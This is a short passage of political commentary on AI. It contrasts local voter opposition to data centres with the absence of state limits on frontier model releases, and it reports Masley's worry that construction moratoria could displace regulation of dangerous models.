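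Accelerationists are right that this wider opposition can restrict AI more than safety advocates have. Voters in nearly 40 towns turned against data centres in one election, while no state has yet limited which frontier models a company may release. Masley fears that voters will see a construction ban as the tough position on AI and model regulation as the industry-friendly one. A politician who has already passed a moratorium might then see little reason to work on a law about dangerous models.
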